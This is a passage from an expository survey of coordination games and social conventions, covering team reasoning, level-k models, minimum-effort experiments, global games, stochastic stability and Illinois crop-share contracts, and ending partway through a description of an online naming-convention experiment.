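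Team reasoning changes the theory more than it may appear to, because the team rather than the person now chooses. Bacharach took it as evidence that standard game theory rests on a dubious individualism. A more conservative reply is that game theory has never specified what kind of thing a player is, so a pair may count as one. A harder question is when people think as a team. If Bob does not, Ann may be making a mistake by doing her part in the best plan. She therefore needs some confidence that he does, which looks much like the expectation she lacked at the start. This problem is mild in Hi-Lo, where a 1/11 chance that Bob does his part is enough, but it is serious in games where a player who does their part alone ends up much worse off.

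The other repair still has each player reason as an individual but drops the assumption of perfect reasoning. In models of limited-depth reasoning, usually called level-k models, a level-0 player chooses without considering the other player. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. The regress of players reasoning about each other therefore ends at level 0. In a variant called cognitive hierarchy theory, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. If a level-0 player tosses a coin in Hi-Lo, a level-1 player has an expected payoff of 5 from High and 0.5 from Low. Level 1 therefore chooses High, and so does every level above it.

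If level-0 players choose a meeting place in New York at random, level-1 players have no reason to prefer any place. But if level-0 players are even slightly more likely to think of Grand Central than of anywhere else, level-1 players go there, and so do players at every higher level. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) treats the version in which people respond to a partner who chooses purely at random as the less exotic rival to team reasoning. Players in these models underestimate how carefully the others reason, but in Hi-Lo they still both choose Hi.

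This approach is closer to Brandenburger and Aumann's than it seems. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) connects the two by treating each player's depth of reasoning as private information, which lets a theory of explicit beliefs cover players who think only a few steps ahead.

The limited-depth and team-reasoning accounts both explain why people choose High, so Hi-Lo cannot decide between them. Testing them against each other requires a game in which one option comes to mind easily and a different one is easy to single out. For example, two people could each choose a meeting place from a list of three famous beach resorts and one dull industrial town. Almost nobody would spontaneously pick the town, so the limited-depth account predicts that they will meet at the most popular resort. If they reason as a team, they might notice that the resorts are hard to tell apart as meeting places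 and choose the town because it is the odd one out.

### What the experiments found

In controlled experiments with money at stake, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (*The Nature of Salience*, 1994) confirmed Schelling's informal finding that people coordinate better than chance when their interests coincide. It is less clear what happens when their interests conflict.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, compared equal prizes with slightly unequal ones. In one question, participants imagined that they and a University of Chicago student would each go to either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building across the street. In the equal version, both would get $100 for choosing the same building. In the unequal version, one would get $110 and the other $100 if they met at the Sears Tower, and the reverse if they met at the AT&T Building. In a second game,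 pairs of anonymous classmates each chose X or Y for real money. In the equal version, matching on either letter paid both players $5. In the unequal version, matching on X paid Player 1 $5 and Player 2 $6, and matching on Y paid the reverse. Crawford and colleagues also ran the unequal game without the letters, so that players had only the amounts of money to go by.

When the prizes were equal, people often matched by choosing the option whose label stood out. When the prizes were even slightly unequal, the labels had much less effect and many pairs failed to match. In the most extreme cases, when the prizes differed by about 2%, pairs matched less often than if they had tossed coins.

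The mixed equilibrium cannot explain a matching rate far below one half. In the $5 and $6 game, each player in this equilibrium chooses their own favourite letter with probability 6/11, so they match with probability 60/121, just under 50%. Each then averages about $2.73, although a player who reliably gave in to the other would get $5.

Limited-depth reasoning accounts for the failures better. A level-1 player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either letter goes for the $6. If both players are at level 1, Player 1 chooses Y, Player 2 chooses X, and they get nothing. Two level-2 players each expect the other to go for the $6, so both give way, and they also fail to match. Only a level-1 player and a level-2 player match. If 70% of people are at level 1 and 30% at level 2, pairs match 42% of the time, and no mix of the two levels can raise that rate above 50%. Crawford and colleagues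 proposed a model of this kind in which labels only break ties. When the prizes are equal, the label decides, but a difference of a dollar or less removes the tie, so the label no longer matters.

Their result is hard to reconcile with Schelling's coin players, most of whom chose heads even though half of them would have won more on tails. The difference may come from the small size or informality of his survey. Either way, a model in which labels only break ties is too extreme, because in some later experiments people used labels even when their interests conflicted.

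In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (2015), Parravano and Poulsen found that larger prizes led more people to choose the option that stood out, but only when both players got the same prize. When the prizes were unequal, matching stayed close to the levels predicted by the mixed equilibrium and by Crawford and colleagues' model, however much money was at stake. This suggests that people reason differently in the two situations. People who see themselves as a team have a reason to try harder when there is more to win, but two people who prefer different meeting places may not see themselves that way.

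*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory in games that people played once. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden got a similarly divided result when they gave players three options and conflicting interests. Choices in some of their games fitted limited-depth reasoning and ruled out a search for a focal point, and the reverse was true in others. Most likely, people can reason in either way and the situation affects which one they use. If so, both theories are much less useful for prediction until somebody can say in advance which situations lead to which kind of reasoning.

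Friends do not always match more often than strangers, though one might expect them to think as a team more readily. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, found all three effects, even in problems where the players' interests did not conflict.

Sugden argued that meeting once does not remove Ann and Bob's difficulty, because they must still agree on what counts as doing the same thing again. Suppose they happened to meet at noon at Grand Central and must now find each other in Chicago. Ann may go to the main railway station and Bob to the most famous building in the city, and both are following the precedent. Any run of past behaviour fits many patterns, so people who learn from it need a shared sense of which pattern to carry forward. Sugden concluded that existing models of learning take this shared sense for granted, and that explaining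 it requires something like Lewis's salience.

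## Team effort that depends on the weakest member

A wrong guess costs little in the Hi-Lo game, but many joint tasks are less forgiving. In 1755 Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them cooperate, while any one of them can catch rabbits alone. Game theorists call games of this kind stag hunts. Mailath recast the story as a team whose output depends on whoever works least. With two workers, each gets:

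| | The other works hard | The other slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Work hard | 5 | 0 |
| Slack | 3 | 3 |

Both working hard is a strict equilibrium, and so is both slacking. A worker who thinks the other will work hard with probability p expects 5p from working hard and 3 from slacking, so hard work is better only if p is above 0.6. Aumann's team, described earlier, plays the same game except that a slacker gets 4 when the other works hard, which raises the threshold to 0.75.

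Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection uses two criteria, which conflict here. Payoff dominance selects hard work, because each worker gets 5 when both work hard and 3 when both slack. Risk dominance selects slacking. In a game with two choices, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. Against such a partner, hard work yields 2.5 on average and slacking yields 3. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, so their theory selects hard work.

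Hard work is riskier in a larger team, even if the payoffs in the table stay the same. One slacker is enough to spoil the result, so a worker needs to be 60% sure that all the others will work hard. If the others decide independently, a worker with five colleagues needs to be about 90% sure of each of them, and a worker with fourteen needs to be about 96% sure.

### Seven equilibria, one result

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put groups of 14 to 16 students in this position. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to anyone. Each then earned, in dollars,

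0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60.

Some of the resulting payoffs were:

| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Any effort level is a strict equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A person who alone goes one step higher pays 10 cents more and gains nothing, while one who goes a step lower saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents because the minimum drops. Equilibrium analysis therefore allows seven outcomes, paying each person from $0.70 to $1.30. The usual ways of narrowing a list of equilibria remove only those that are fragile in some respect, so they leave all seven. Payoff dominance does select one, in which everyone chooses 7.

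The large groups moved toward the lowest effort instead. In the first round, 31% of players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort in each of the seven groups was 1. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that 72% of the players had dropped to 1 within ten rounds.

The players had understood the game. In a second phase the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never pay less than choosing a lower number. In the first round of this phase 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. The experimenters then restored the 10-cent cost, and within five rounds 84% of the players were choosing 1, although they had just seen one another choose 7.

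Some of the players then played the original game in pairs. Efforts showed no clear trend when partners changed every round, but when partners stayed the same, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds. A player with a fixed partner can afford to lead. If one chooses 7 while the other is at 4, the leader gives up 30 cents that round and recovers it in a single round once the other also chooses 7. Leading doesn't work in a group of fifteen, because the lowest effort rises only when every player at that level moves up.

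Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the lowest effort in the fifth round from several experiments on games of this type, all with fixed groups:

| Group size | Groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

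A later experiment with groups of three and six, *The role of gender composition and size of the group* (2015), also found a significant effect of group size. Whether the groups were all male, all female or mixed made no significant difference.

### How the lowest effort falls

Raising effort by one step costs a player 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everyone else's effort is at least that high, so a player who is unsure of the others should do it only if the chance of that is above one half. With one partner, the player should choose about the middle of the range they expect from the partner. With fourteen others who choose independently, the player must be about 95% sure of each one, so the best choice is close to the lowest effort they can reasonably imagine anybody making.

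That accounts for caution in the first round, but first-round choices were not very cautious. The rest happened through adjustment. Vincent Crawford, one of the economists who tested focal points with unequal prizes, modelled it in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (1997). Players begin with efforts scattered around a common average. After that, each player i chooses

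effort now = (1 − β) × own last effort + β × last lowest effort + εᵢ.

The number β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far players move towards the previous minimum. The last term, εᵢ, is a random deviation for each player, representing the different conclusions people draw from the same result. Its typical size shrinks as the players learn to predict one another.

Suppose that the lowest effort is 4 and β is one half, so each player moves halfway from their last choice towards the minimum. A player who chose 6 now aims for 5, and a player who chose 4 stays at 4. Without the random term, the players above 4 would drift down to 4 and the group would settle there. With the random term, someone at or near 4 is likely to try 3, especially in a large group, and everyone then adjusts towards 3. A deviation upwards has no such effect, because one person cannot raise the minimum. In the experiment,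 the lowest effort fell in 9 of the 13 cases where it had room to fall. The decline stops when the players' choices are close enough that nobody undershoots, or when they reach 1, which large groups did first.

The model also explains a different result from the same laboratory. In a second set of experiments, each member of a nine-person group earned more when the group's median effort was higher and when their own effort was close to it. These groups settled on whatever the median had been in the first round, which was usually neither the best nor the worst of the seven equilibria. One person's deviation hardly ever moves a median, so effort did not drift downward. Crawford compares the two games to faculty meetings. If a meeting can start only when every member has arrived, nobody wants to arrive before the last person, so meetings start later and later. With a quorum of half, a few latecomers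 matter much less.

His earlier paper describes the contrast in terms of stability. Everyone choosing 7 is a strict equilibrium, but if one of fifteen players chooses 6 by mistake, 6 becomes the best response for the other fourteen. Strictness ensures only that a player who deviates alone does worse, not that 7 remains the best choice for the others.

The 1997 model's estimates come from the experiments it explains, so their agreement with those experiments is not a strong test of the model. Its more important prediction is that effort should stay high in a group that avoids early scatter, and other experimenters have tested ways to avoid it.

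### Avoiding the bottom and climbing out

Firms much larger than fifteen people manage to coordinate, and Weber suggested that this is because most of them start small. In each group of twelve students, he had two play for five or six rounds, then added the others, nearly always one by one, on a schedule that all twelve knew. Every payoff was 40 cents lower than van Huyck's, so a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 lost money.

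In nine sessions, newcomers saw the lowest effort of every earlier round. When these groups reached twelve members, the lowest effort was still 7 in three of them, 5 in one, 4 in one and 3 in one, and had fallen to 1 in the other three. In three further sessions, newcomers knew nothing of the group's history, and the lowest effort was 1 in all three groups by the time they had eight members. It also fell to 1 in five groups that started with twelve. Growing slowly therefore helps, but only if newcomers know the group's history. Players in one session influence each other, so the evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. When Weber treated each session as a single observation, the difference between the grown groups and those that started with twelve was significant only at the 10% level.

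The gains did not always last either. The group at 4 soon dropped to 1, and in four sessions the lowest effort fell in one of the last two rounds. Another group set a precedent that Weber had not intended. Its minimum dropped by one when somebody joined, and several members came to expect this and lowered their effort in advance. Sugden's point about precedent applies here, because the group could have read its history as "we choose 7" but instead read it as "we lose a step with each newcomer". In a separate experiment, Weber let a player acting as manager decide how fast the group grew. All four managers added people too quickly and saw the minimum fall. Two of them started again more slowly and ended with twelve people at 6 and 7.

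A group already stuck at low effort needs a different remedy, since all its members have to raise their effort at once. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper gave small groups with a history of low effort a larger bonus for coordinating. Effort rose, a big increase in the bonus worked no better than a small one, and most of the improvement remained after the bonus shrank again. The gain lasted much better than the one van Huyck's players made during their rounds of free effort. Group size is a plausible reason, since Brandts and Cooper's teams had four members and each player had only three others to trust after the bonus changed.

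Van Huyck and his colleagues also tried auctioning places in a median game. In each round, eighteen people bid for nine places. In all eight groups, the price rose to a level that players could recover only if everybody chose 7, and within three to five rounds everybody did. Without the auction, all six groups had settled on a worse outcome. An auction selects optimistic players, but Crawford thinks this explains only part of the improvement. Buyers can also infer from a high price what the other buyers must be expecting. The median game is easier than the weakest-member game, though, and later experiments on related games suggest that auctions don't always work.

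Mailath expects talking to solve this problem in his version of the stag hunt if the team is small. A worker who plans to slack gets 3 whatever the other does, and so has no reason to promise hard work. According to Weber, experiments support this for small groups, but large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate. This may be because every promise has to hold, and while a promise that is 90% reliable is enough in a pair, fourteen independent promises of that kind all hold only 23% of the time.

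Evidence is mixed on whether playing more rounds helps groups coordinate. Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl Ehrhart reported in 1998 that groups of eight reached the best equilibrium more often in longer games: one group in six with 10 rounds, three in six with 30 and five in six with 90. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe looked for the same effect in 78 groups of four in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (2023). Only 3 of 38 groups reached the best equilibrium in 10 rounds, and 4 of 40 in 50 rounds. Larger stakes made no difference. Effort rose when players got new partners or began another block of rounds, but it fell again within a few rounds.

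The replication was not exact. The experimenters expected Danish students to coordinate unusually well, so they chose payoffs under which an extra step of effort is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else matches it is above two thirds. But their groups were half the size, which should have made coordination easier. They also had many more groups than the 1998 study, which had only six per condition, so the newer result deserves more weight. In the newer study, players above the minimum lowered their effort to match it however long they had left to play, as in Crawford's model.

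### Can slight doubt about payoffs select an equilibrium?

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed in 1993 that multiple equilibria arise partly from the assumption that everybody knows the payoffs exactly. Their approach, known as global games, can be applied to Mailath's two workers by replacing the safe payoff of 3 with an unknown number x, which could lie anywhere from below 0 to above 5. Each worker sees x with a tiny private error.

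A worker who sees a figure above 5 slacks whatever the other does, because hard work never yields more than 5. A worker who sees 4.99 knows there is roughly an even chance that the other has seen a higher figure and, if so, will nearly always slack. Hard work is then worth little more than 2.5, so this worker slacks too. A worker who sees 4.9 can then reason the same way, and so on down to 2.5, where even odds make the two choices equally good. A similar argument starts below 0, where hard work is always better, and works up to 2.5.

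So each worker slacks if the figure they see is above 2.5 and works hard if it is below, however small the errors are. Mailath's safe payoff is 3, so both slack. The argument selects the risk-dominant equilibrium with no assumption that people like safety. (Rare mistakes over a very long run can favour the same equilibrium, as the case of crop-share contracts will show.) In a team of n workers, the figure seen by a worker exactly at the cutoff has only a 1/n chance of being the highest, and the others all work hard only if it is the highest. The cutoff therefore falls to 5/n, or about 0.33 for a team of fifteen.

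By the same reasoning, an extra step of effort under van Huyck's payoffs is worthwhile only if 1/n is above one half. Pairs are exactly at that threshold, and any larger group should fall to the lowest effort. This prediction fits the groups of six or more very well but the groups of three only loosely, since 37% of them were at the lowest effort in the fifth round and 18% were at the highest.

It is worse at explaining how people get there. If players had reasoned this way, they would have chosen 1 immediately, but only 2% did. Crawford adds that the chain of inferences goes far beyond what people in experiments usually manage. He also finds that the model can reproduce either the effect of group size or the tendency of groups to settle on a single effort, but not both. When errors are very small, every group settles on the lowest effort, whatever its size. When errors are larger, group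 size has a more gradual effect, but some players keep choosing differently from the rest.

### Risk dominance in 970 players

Two-person stag hunts allow a cleaner test, because experimenters can vary the payoffs without changing the group. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 players in 18 versions of the game. The players chose between abstract options, which correspond to Mailath's hard work and slacking. Slacking was risk-dominant in 14 of the versions. By the eighth round, nobody worked hard in some of these versions, while 90% did in one. People worked hard more often where hard work was risk-dominant, but many groups reached the better equilibrium where it was not.

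A graded measure did better than either criterion. It is the highest probability of slacking by the other player at which hard work is still the best response, which game theorists call the size of the basin of attraction. In Mailath's game it is 0.4, and hard work is risk-dominant when it exceeds 0.5. Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which players faced sixteen stag hunts in every round with a new partner each time. Six of the sixteen came out like this after fifteen rounds:

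| Size of basin for hard work | Risk-dominant choice | Players who worked hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | slack | 9% |
| 0.20 | slack | 50% |
| 0.33 | slack | 10% |
| 0.53 | work hard | 40% |
| 0.57 | work hard | 57% |
| 0.77 | work hard | 97% |

The general trend is upwards, but the row with 0.20 is a clear exception, and a basin just above one half did not produce a majority. Results also varied between sessions with identical payoffs. In the game with a basin of 0.57, more than 90% of players ended up working hard in one session and fewer than 20% in another. Dislike of gambling doesn't explain the failed predictions, because behaviour hardly changed when the experimenters paid players in chances of winning $35, a method designed to make people neutral towards risk. Conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance doesn't explain every failure either. In the game studied in *Why Do Experimental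 Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and only half the players chose its strategy.

In one of the sixteen games, with a basin of 0.38, only 20% of players worked hard by the last round. When Dal Bó and colleagues had other players play only this game, round after round, the share working hard rose with experience to a high level, although slacking was still the risk-dominant choice. This is the hardest of these comparisons to explain with a theory that selects equilibria from payoffs alone, because the payoffs were the same in both cases.

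## Crop-share contracts in Illinois

A farmer who rents a field for a share of the harvest has to agree with its owner on how to divide the crop. Any split that leaves both better off than no deal is an equilibrium, since a person who alone insists on a different one gets nothing. Many splits meet this condition, but John Stuart Mill observed in 1848 that landowners and tenants used few of them. In Italy and France the tenant usually kept half, around Naples the landlord took two-thirds, and within a district the proportion did not vary "from farm to farm, or from tenant to tenant".

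Young and Burke found much the same in modern Illinois in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (2000), the working paper behind a 2001 journal article. They analysed 935 crop-share contracts from a 1995 survey of farmers. Over 98% gave the tenant a half, three-fifths or two-thirds of the crop, according to Young's 2015 review. In the north of the state, 95% of contracts split the crop in half. In the south, 54% gave the tenant two-thirds, 31% gave three-fifths and 14% gave half. The line between the regions roughly follows the southern edge of the last great ice sheet, and the land to its north is flatter and on average more fertile.

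Isolation or ignorance cannot explain this uniformity, because Illinois tenants own expensive machinery, keep up with new seeds and techniques, and often rent from several owners at once.

### What the soil ought to decide

If each pair bargained over the conditions of its own farm, the share would depend on the soil. Agronomists rate Illinois soils by what they yield under a fixed routine of seed, fertiliser and labour. Under the basic routine, an acre rated θ yields about 1.04θ − 0.86 bushels of corn. Burke and Young (2000), in *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, assume that the landowner offers just enough to keep the tenant from taking other work. Let w be what the tenant could earn elsewhere, c the cost of the tenant's supplies and R the value of the crop, all per acre. The tenant's share s must then satisfy sR = w + c, so

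s = (w + c) / R.

Better soil raises R and so lowers the share a tenant needs. Suppose half the crop, about 44 bushels, is just enough for a tenant on soil rated 85, which is close to the Illinois average. To get the same 44 bushels, the tenant would need 71% of the crop on soil rated 60, but only 42% on soil rated 100.

Contracts in Tazewell County, in the north, show no such slope. Its best farms are almost twice as productive as its worst, and nearly all of them split the crop in half. In Effingham County, in the south, tenants most often get two-thirds. Shares vary more there, but farms with very different soils use the same share, and farms with the same soil use different shares. On soils rated between 60 and 70, northern tenants almost always get half, while southern tenants almost always get three-fifths or two-thirds. Farm wages cannot explain the gap, because they were about 5%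 higher in the north.

### Learning from a sample, with mistakes

In the theory Young applied to these contracts, people look at a little recent practice, respond sensibly to it, and occasionally make mistakes. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that such a population can learn to play a coordination game without common knowledge. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed a similar model in which successful strategies spread and a few players switch at random.

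A population that never made mistakes would stay forever in whichever convention its history led it to. Mistakes eventually break every convention, but some conventions take many more mistakes to break than others. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it over the very long run does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer. Usually only one state is stochastically stable, and the population spends almost all its time there when mistakes are rare.

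To apply the test to Mailath's team game from the previous section, suppose 100 workers play it in random pairs. Working hard is then better only when more than 60% of the others work hard. If everyone is working hard, about 40 people have to slack by mistake in the same round before slacking becomes the best response for the rest. If everyone is slacking, about 60 have to work hard by mistake.

Suppose each worker errs with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. Forty simultaneous errors are then more than ten billion billion times as likely as sixty. The population therefore leaves all-high effort far more easily than all-low effort, and spends nearly all its time in all-low effort. This ratio grows as errors become rarer, so only all-low effort is stochastically stable. Kandori and colleagues proved more generally that in symmetric games with two choices and two strict equilibria,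 the risk-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable one.

The theory favours compromise contracts. In an example from Young's 2007 article on norms, contract A pays the landowner 5 and the tenant 1, contract B pays each of them 3, and a pair that fails to agree gets nothing. A third contract, the reverse of A, behaves in the same way as A. If 100 landowners and 100 tenants all use A, about 25 landowners must offer B by mistake before tenants do better by holding out for B. If they all use B, about 38 tenants must ask for A by mistake before landowners do better by insisting on A. It takes more mistakes to displace B, so B is stochastically stable.

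How many past deals people know about also matters. One unusual deal will change the expectations of a tenant who has heard of only two recent deals, but will barely affect those of a tenant who has heard of eight. A group whose members know little should therefore end up with worse terms. Gallo tested this in a 2014 experiment that Young reviewed. Six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computerised seller over 17 units. In some groups every buyer had four neighbours who passed on news of the seller's demands, and in others five of the six buyers had only one. Customary divisions emerged in 11 of 13 trials, after 33 rounds on average, and the better-informed groups demanded about 10% more.

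### Rent and conformity on a map

Young and Burke adapted the theory to farms with neighbours. From time to time a landowner and tenant renegotiate, and the owner offers a share x that the tenant will accept. If the crop on the farm is worth v, the owner's payoff is

(1 − x)v + γ × (number of neighbouring farms that use the same share).

The first term is rent, and the second is the advantage of following custom, weighted by γ. Owners usually choose the share with the highest payoff, but not always. They choose each acceptable share with probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), so a mistake is less likely the more it lowers the payoff, and mistakes become rarer as β grows.

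This process has a potential function, a single number for the whole population that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone switches. In the team game with two workers, the potential is 2 when both work hard, 3 when both slack and 0 when they differ. A worker who joins a hard-working partner earns 5 instead of 3, and the potential also rises by 2. The process settles where the potential is highest, which in this game is when both slack, although both would earn more if both worked hard.

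For the farms, the potential is r + γc, where r is the total rent to land and c is the number of neighbouring pairs with matching contracts. If a switch raises an owner's rent by 8 and costs three matches, both the owner's payoff and the potential change by 8 − 3γ. Young and Burke's theorem gives the long-run probability of any pattern of contracts across the state:

probability ∝ e^(β(r + γc)).

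The probability of a pattern grows exponentially with its total rent plus γ times its number of matches. When β is large, the process is nearly always in a pattern that maximises that sum.

Young and Burke illustrated this with an imaginary state in which an acre yields $85 on high-quality soil, $70 on medium and $60 on low. High and medium soils are mixed in the north, medium and low in the south. Tenants need at least $32 an acre, and shares come in steps of 10%. Without conformity, tenants get 40% on high soil, 50% on medium and 60% on low. With γ = 3, an owner of high-quality land whose eight neighbours all give their tenants 50% would gain $8.50 an acre in rent by giving 40%, but would lose 24 in conformity payoff, 3 for each neighbour. At the level of noise in their simulation (β = 0.2), that owner is about 22 times as likely to choose 50% as 40%.

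Their simulations with γ = 3 settled on 50% in the north and 60% in the south, with pockets of other shares. Raising γ to 8 made each region more uniform but did not merge the two. A single statewide custom would have to give tenants at least 60%, since half of a $60 crop does not meet the southern tenants' minimum. For 100 northern farms, that would cost owners $775 in total compared with a 50% custom. With separate customs, the only losses come from mismatches along the border. In a larger state, the rent northern owners would lose under a single custom grows faster than the border.

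Young and Burke could not estimate γ, because the survey recorded only each farm's county. They cited bargaining experiments in four countries as indirect support. In those experiments, people judged an offer by how far it fell from the usual local offer rather than by its size.

### Four predictions, and the rival explanations

The theory predicts that a custom will persist for a long time even when conditions change. When the custom changes, it will change suddenly, because each person who switches makes switching more attractive to others. Neighbours will behave alike, while distant communities will differ. People's choices will vary less than their circumstances, which Young calls compression.

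Illinois fits the prediction about regions, though Young and Burke built the model with that pattern in mind. There is also good evidence that customary shares persist. Farm accounts from 1977 to 1994 imply average tenant shares close to those in the 1995 survey, and AgriNews' *Less traditional cash rent leases in 2026 survey* (2026) reports that 50% is still the typical split in northern and central Illinois. The 1995 survey contains no switch from one customary share to another, so it cannot test whether such switches are sudden. Many owners have dropped the share contract. According to *Tenure Characteristics of Illinois Farmland*, cash rent has covered more of the average farm than crop-sharing has in every year since 2006.

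If crop shares don't adjust for soil quality, tenants on better land should earn more for the same work. Burke (2015) tested this in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, using about 5,000 farm records from 1980 to 1994. Tenants' net income rose by $0.56 an acre for each point of soil rating. On 500 acres, ten extra points added $2,800 a year, about 15% of the median tenant's income.

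Tenants' higher pay on better land does not seem to reflect greater skill, because yields rose too slowly with soil rating. A tenant who keeps half of any extra crop would have to add about 2.1 bushels per point to repay the owner in full. The actual increase was 0.94 bushels, slightly less than the 1.04 that soil alone would produce under the agronomists' fixed routine. Burke also found that income was not significantly riskier on good land, so the extra pay was not compensation for risk. Owners might pay more to keep good tenants from leaving, but on a farm of median size that would make sense only if finding a new tenant cost at least $64,000, about three times a tenant's yearly income from such a farm. Burke could not rule out benefits that no survey records, such as careful upkeep of barns and soil.

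Allen and Lueck (2007), in *Customs and Incentives in Contracts*, offer a serious alternative. Tenants tend to overwork land they do not own, and a larger share makes this worse, but a smaller share leads them to put in less effort and fewer supplies. Allen and Lueck calculate that the best compromise gives the tenant close to half the crop when the parties share the cost of seed and fertiliser. The tenant's best share rises to two-thirds if the tenant pays for one input alone, and to three-quarters if the tenant pays for two. This fits Illinois well, since northern owners shared such costs in 96% of cases and southern owners in 33%. Half shares also dominated corn and soybean contracts in Nebraska and South Dakota when the parties shared costs, but made up barely 20% when they did not.

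Cost-sharing probably explains much of the difference between north and south. In Burke's estimates, southern tenants did not earn significantly more than northern ones on the same soil after deducting their costs. Cost-sharing explains the uniformity within the north less well. Allen and Lueck's calculation treats several varying quantities as constants, and Burke argues that it also requires the best tenants to be on the best land, which the yields do not support. However, Allen and Lueck's data from Nebraska and South Dakota are evidence against a broad appeal to custom. Cash rents there took 140 different values, and the most common accounted for only about 8% of contracts, so whatever keeps shares at simple fractions does not keep rents at round customary sums.

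### How long is the long run?

Stochastic stability describes where a population spends its time in the long run, which can be very far off. In the team of 100 with a 10% error rate, 40 or more people err together about once in 340 trillion rounds, or more than 900 billion years at one round a day. If the theory applied only over such long periods, the starting point would explain every observed custom, and Illinois farmers could be splitting crops in half simply because the first tenants there did.

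Glenn Ellison replied in 1993 that people mostly respond to a few neighbours rather than to everybody. If the 100 workers stand in a ring and each responds only to the two people beside them, a worker with one slacking neighbour does better to slack, because slacking is risk-dominant. If two adjacent workers slack by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and their outer neighbours start slacking too. The patch grows by two people a round and covers the ring in about 49 rounds. Even with an error rate of 1%, some adjacent pair errs together about once in 100 rounds. A patch of hard workers among slackers shrinks from both ends. So the ring reaches the same equilibrium as the mixed population, within a couple of hundred rounds.

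For many years it was an open question whether the same equilibrium prevails on every network. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) credits Marcin Peski with showing in 2010 that everyone making the risk-dominant choice is stochastically stable on any network, if people respond to their neighbours and err at a uniform rate.

To study the waiting time, Gabriel Kreindler and Young kept the error rate at a realistic level instead of letting it shrink towards zero. They found that a new choice spreads quickly through a network of any size or shape if its advantage is large enough and people's responses are noisy enough. The prediction is less precise, however, because a noisy population never settles fully into one convention. Young acknowledges that the basic models do not show how quickly a norm will form in practice.

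### Mistakes on purpose

The error rate may also depend on the situation. Suppose members of a hard-working team are careful and err 1% of the time, while slackers err 10% of the time. Forty errors at 1% are much less likely than sixty at 10%, so the state in which everyone works hard becomes the one that lasts. Sebastian Ille found that when the chance of an error depends on how much the player loses by making it, the long-run prediction holds for some kinds of game and can change for others.

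Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, object to the idea that departures from custom are accidents. In the example of contracts A and B, landowners' mistakes overturn the contract that favours landowners, and tenants' mistakes overturn the equal one, so each group loses by the change its own mistakes cause. In strikes and land occupations, by contrast, people break a custom in the hope of a better one.

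Hwang and colleagues therefore let people depart from a custom deliberately, in the direction that would benefit their own group. To end A, more than five-eighths of the tenants have to refuse the contract, at which point landowners do better to offer B. To end B, more than three-quarters of the landowners have to hold out for A. With 100 people on each side, it takes 63 tenants to end A and 76 landowners to end B, so B, the equal contract, still lasts longer. With 500 tenants and 100 landowners, however, 313 tenants have to refuse at the same time, and the unequal contract becomes stochastically stable, because a large group of people who decide independently very rarely moves together by chance. An unequal custom can therefore survive for a very long time without laws to protect it, even if it produces less in total than an equal one. This result assumes that tenants act separately, and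 an organised union or a committed minority that never gives in would change the calculation.

Experiments support the idea that many errors have a purpose. Lim and Neary, whose results Hwang and colleagues cite, found that people departed from their best response about 2% of the time when their group preferred that response, and about 21% of the time when it did not.

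## Naming a face: how a convention forms and is overturned

Nobody recorded how Illinois farmers came to split their crops in half. To watch a convention form, experimenters need a question that people have no custom for, such as what to call a stranger in a photograph.

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited people over the internet and put them into groups of 24, 48 or 96. In each round, two players saw the same photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it without seeing the other's answer. If the names matched, each player gained 50 cents. If not, each lost 25 cents, although nobody's total could fall below zero. The players then saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners. The face stayed the same throughout. Players didn't know the size of their group and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

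The groups differed in who could meet whom. In some, the players formed a ring and each met only the four nearest. In others, each player had four partners chosen at random. In the rest, anyone could meet anyone.

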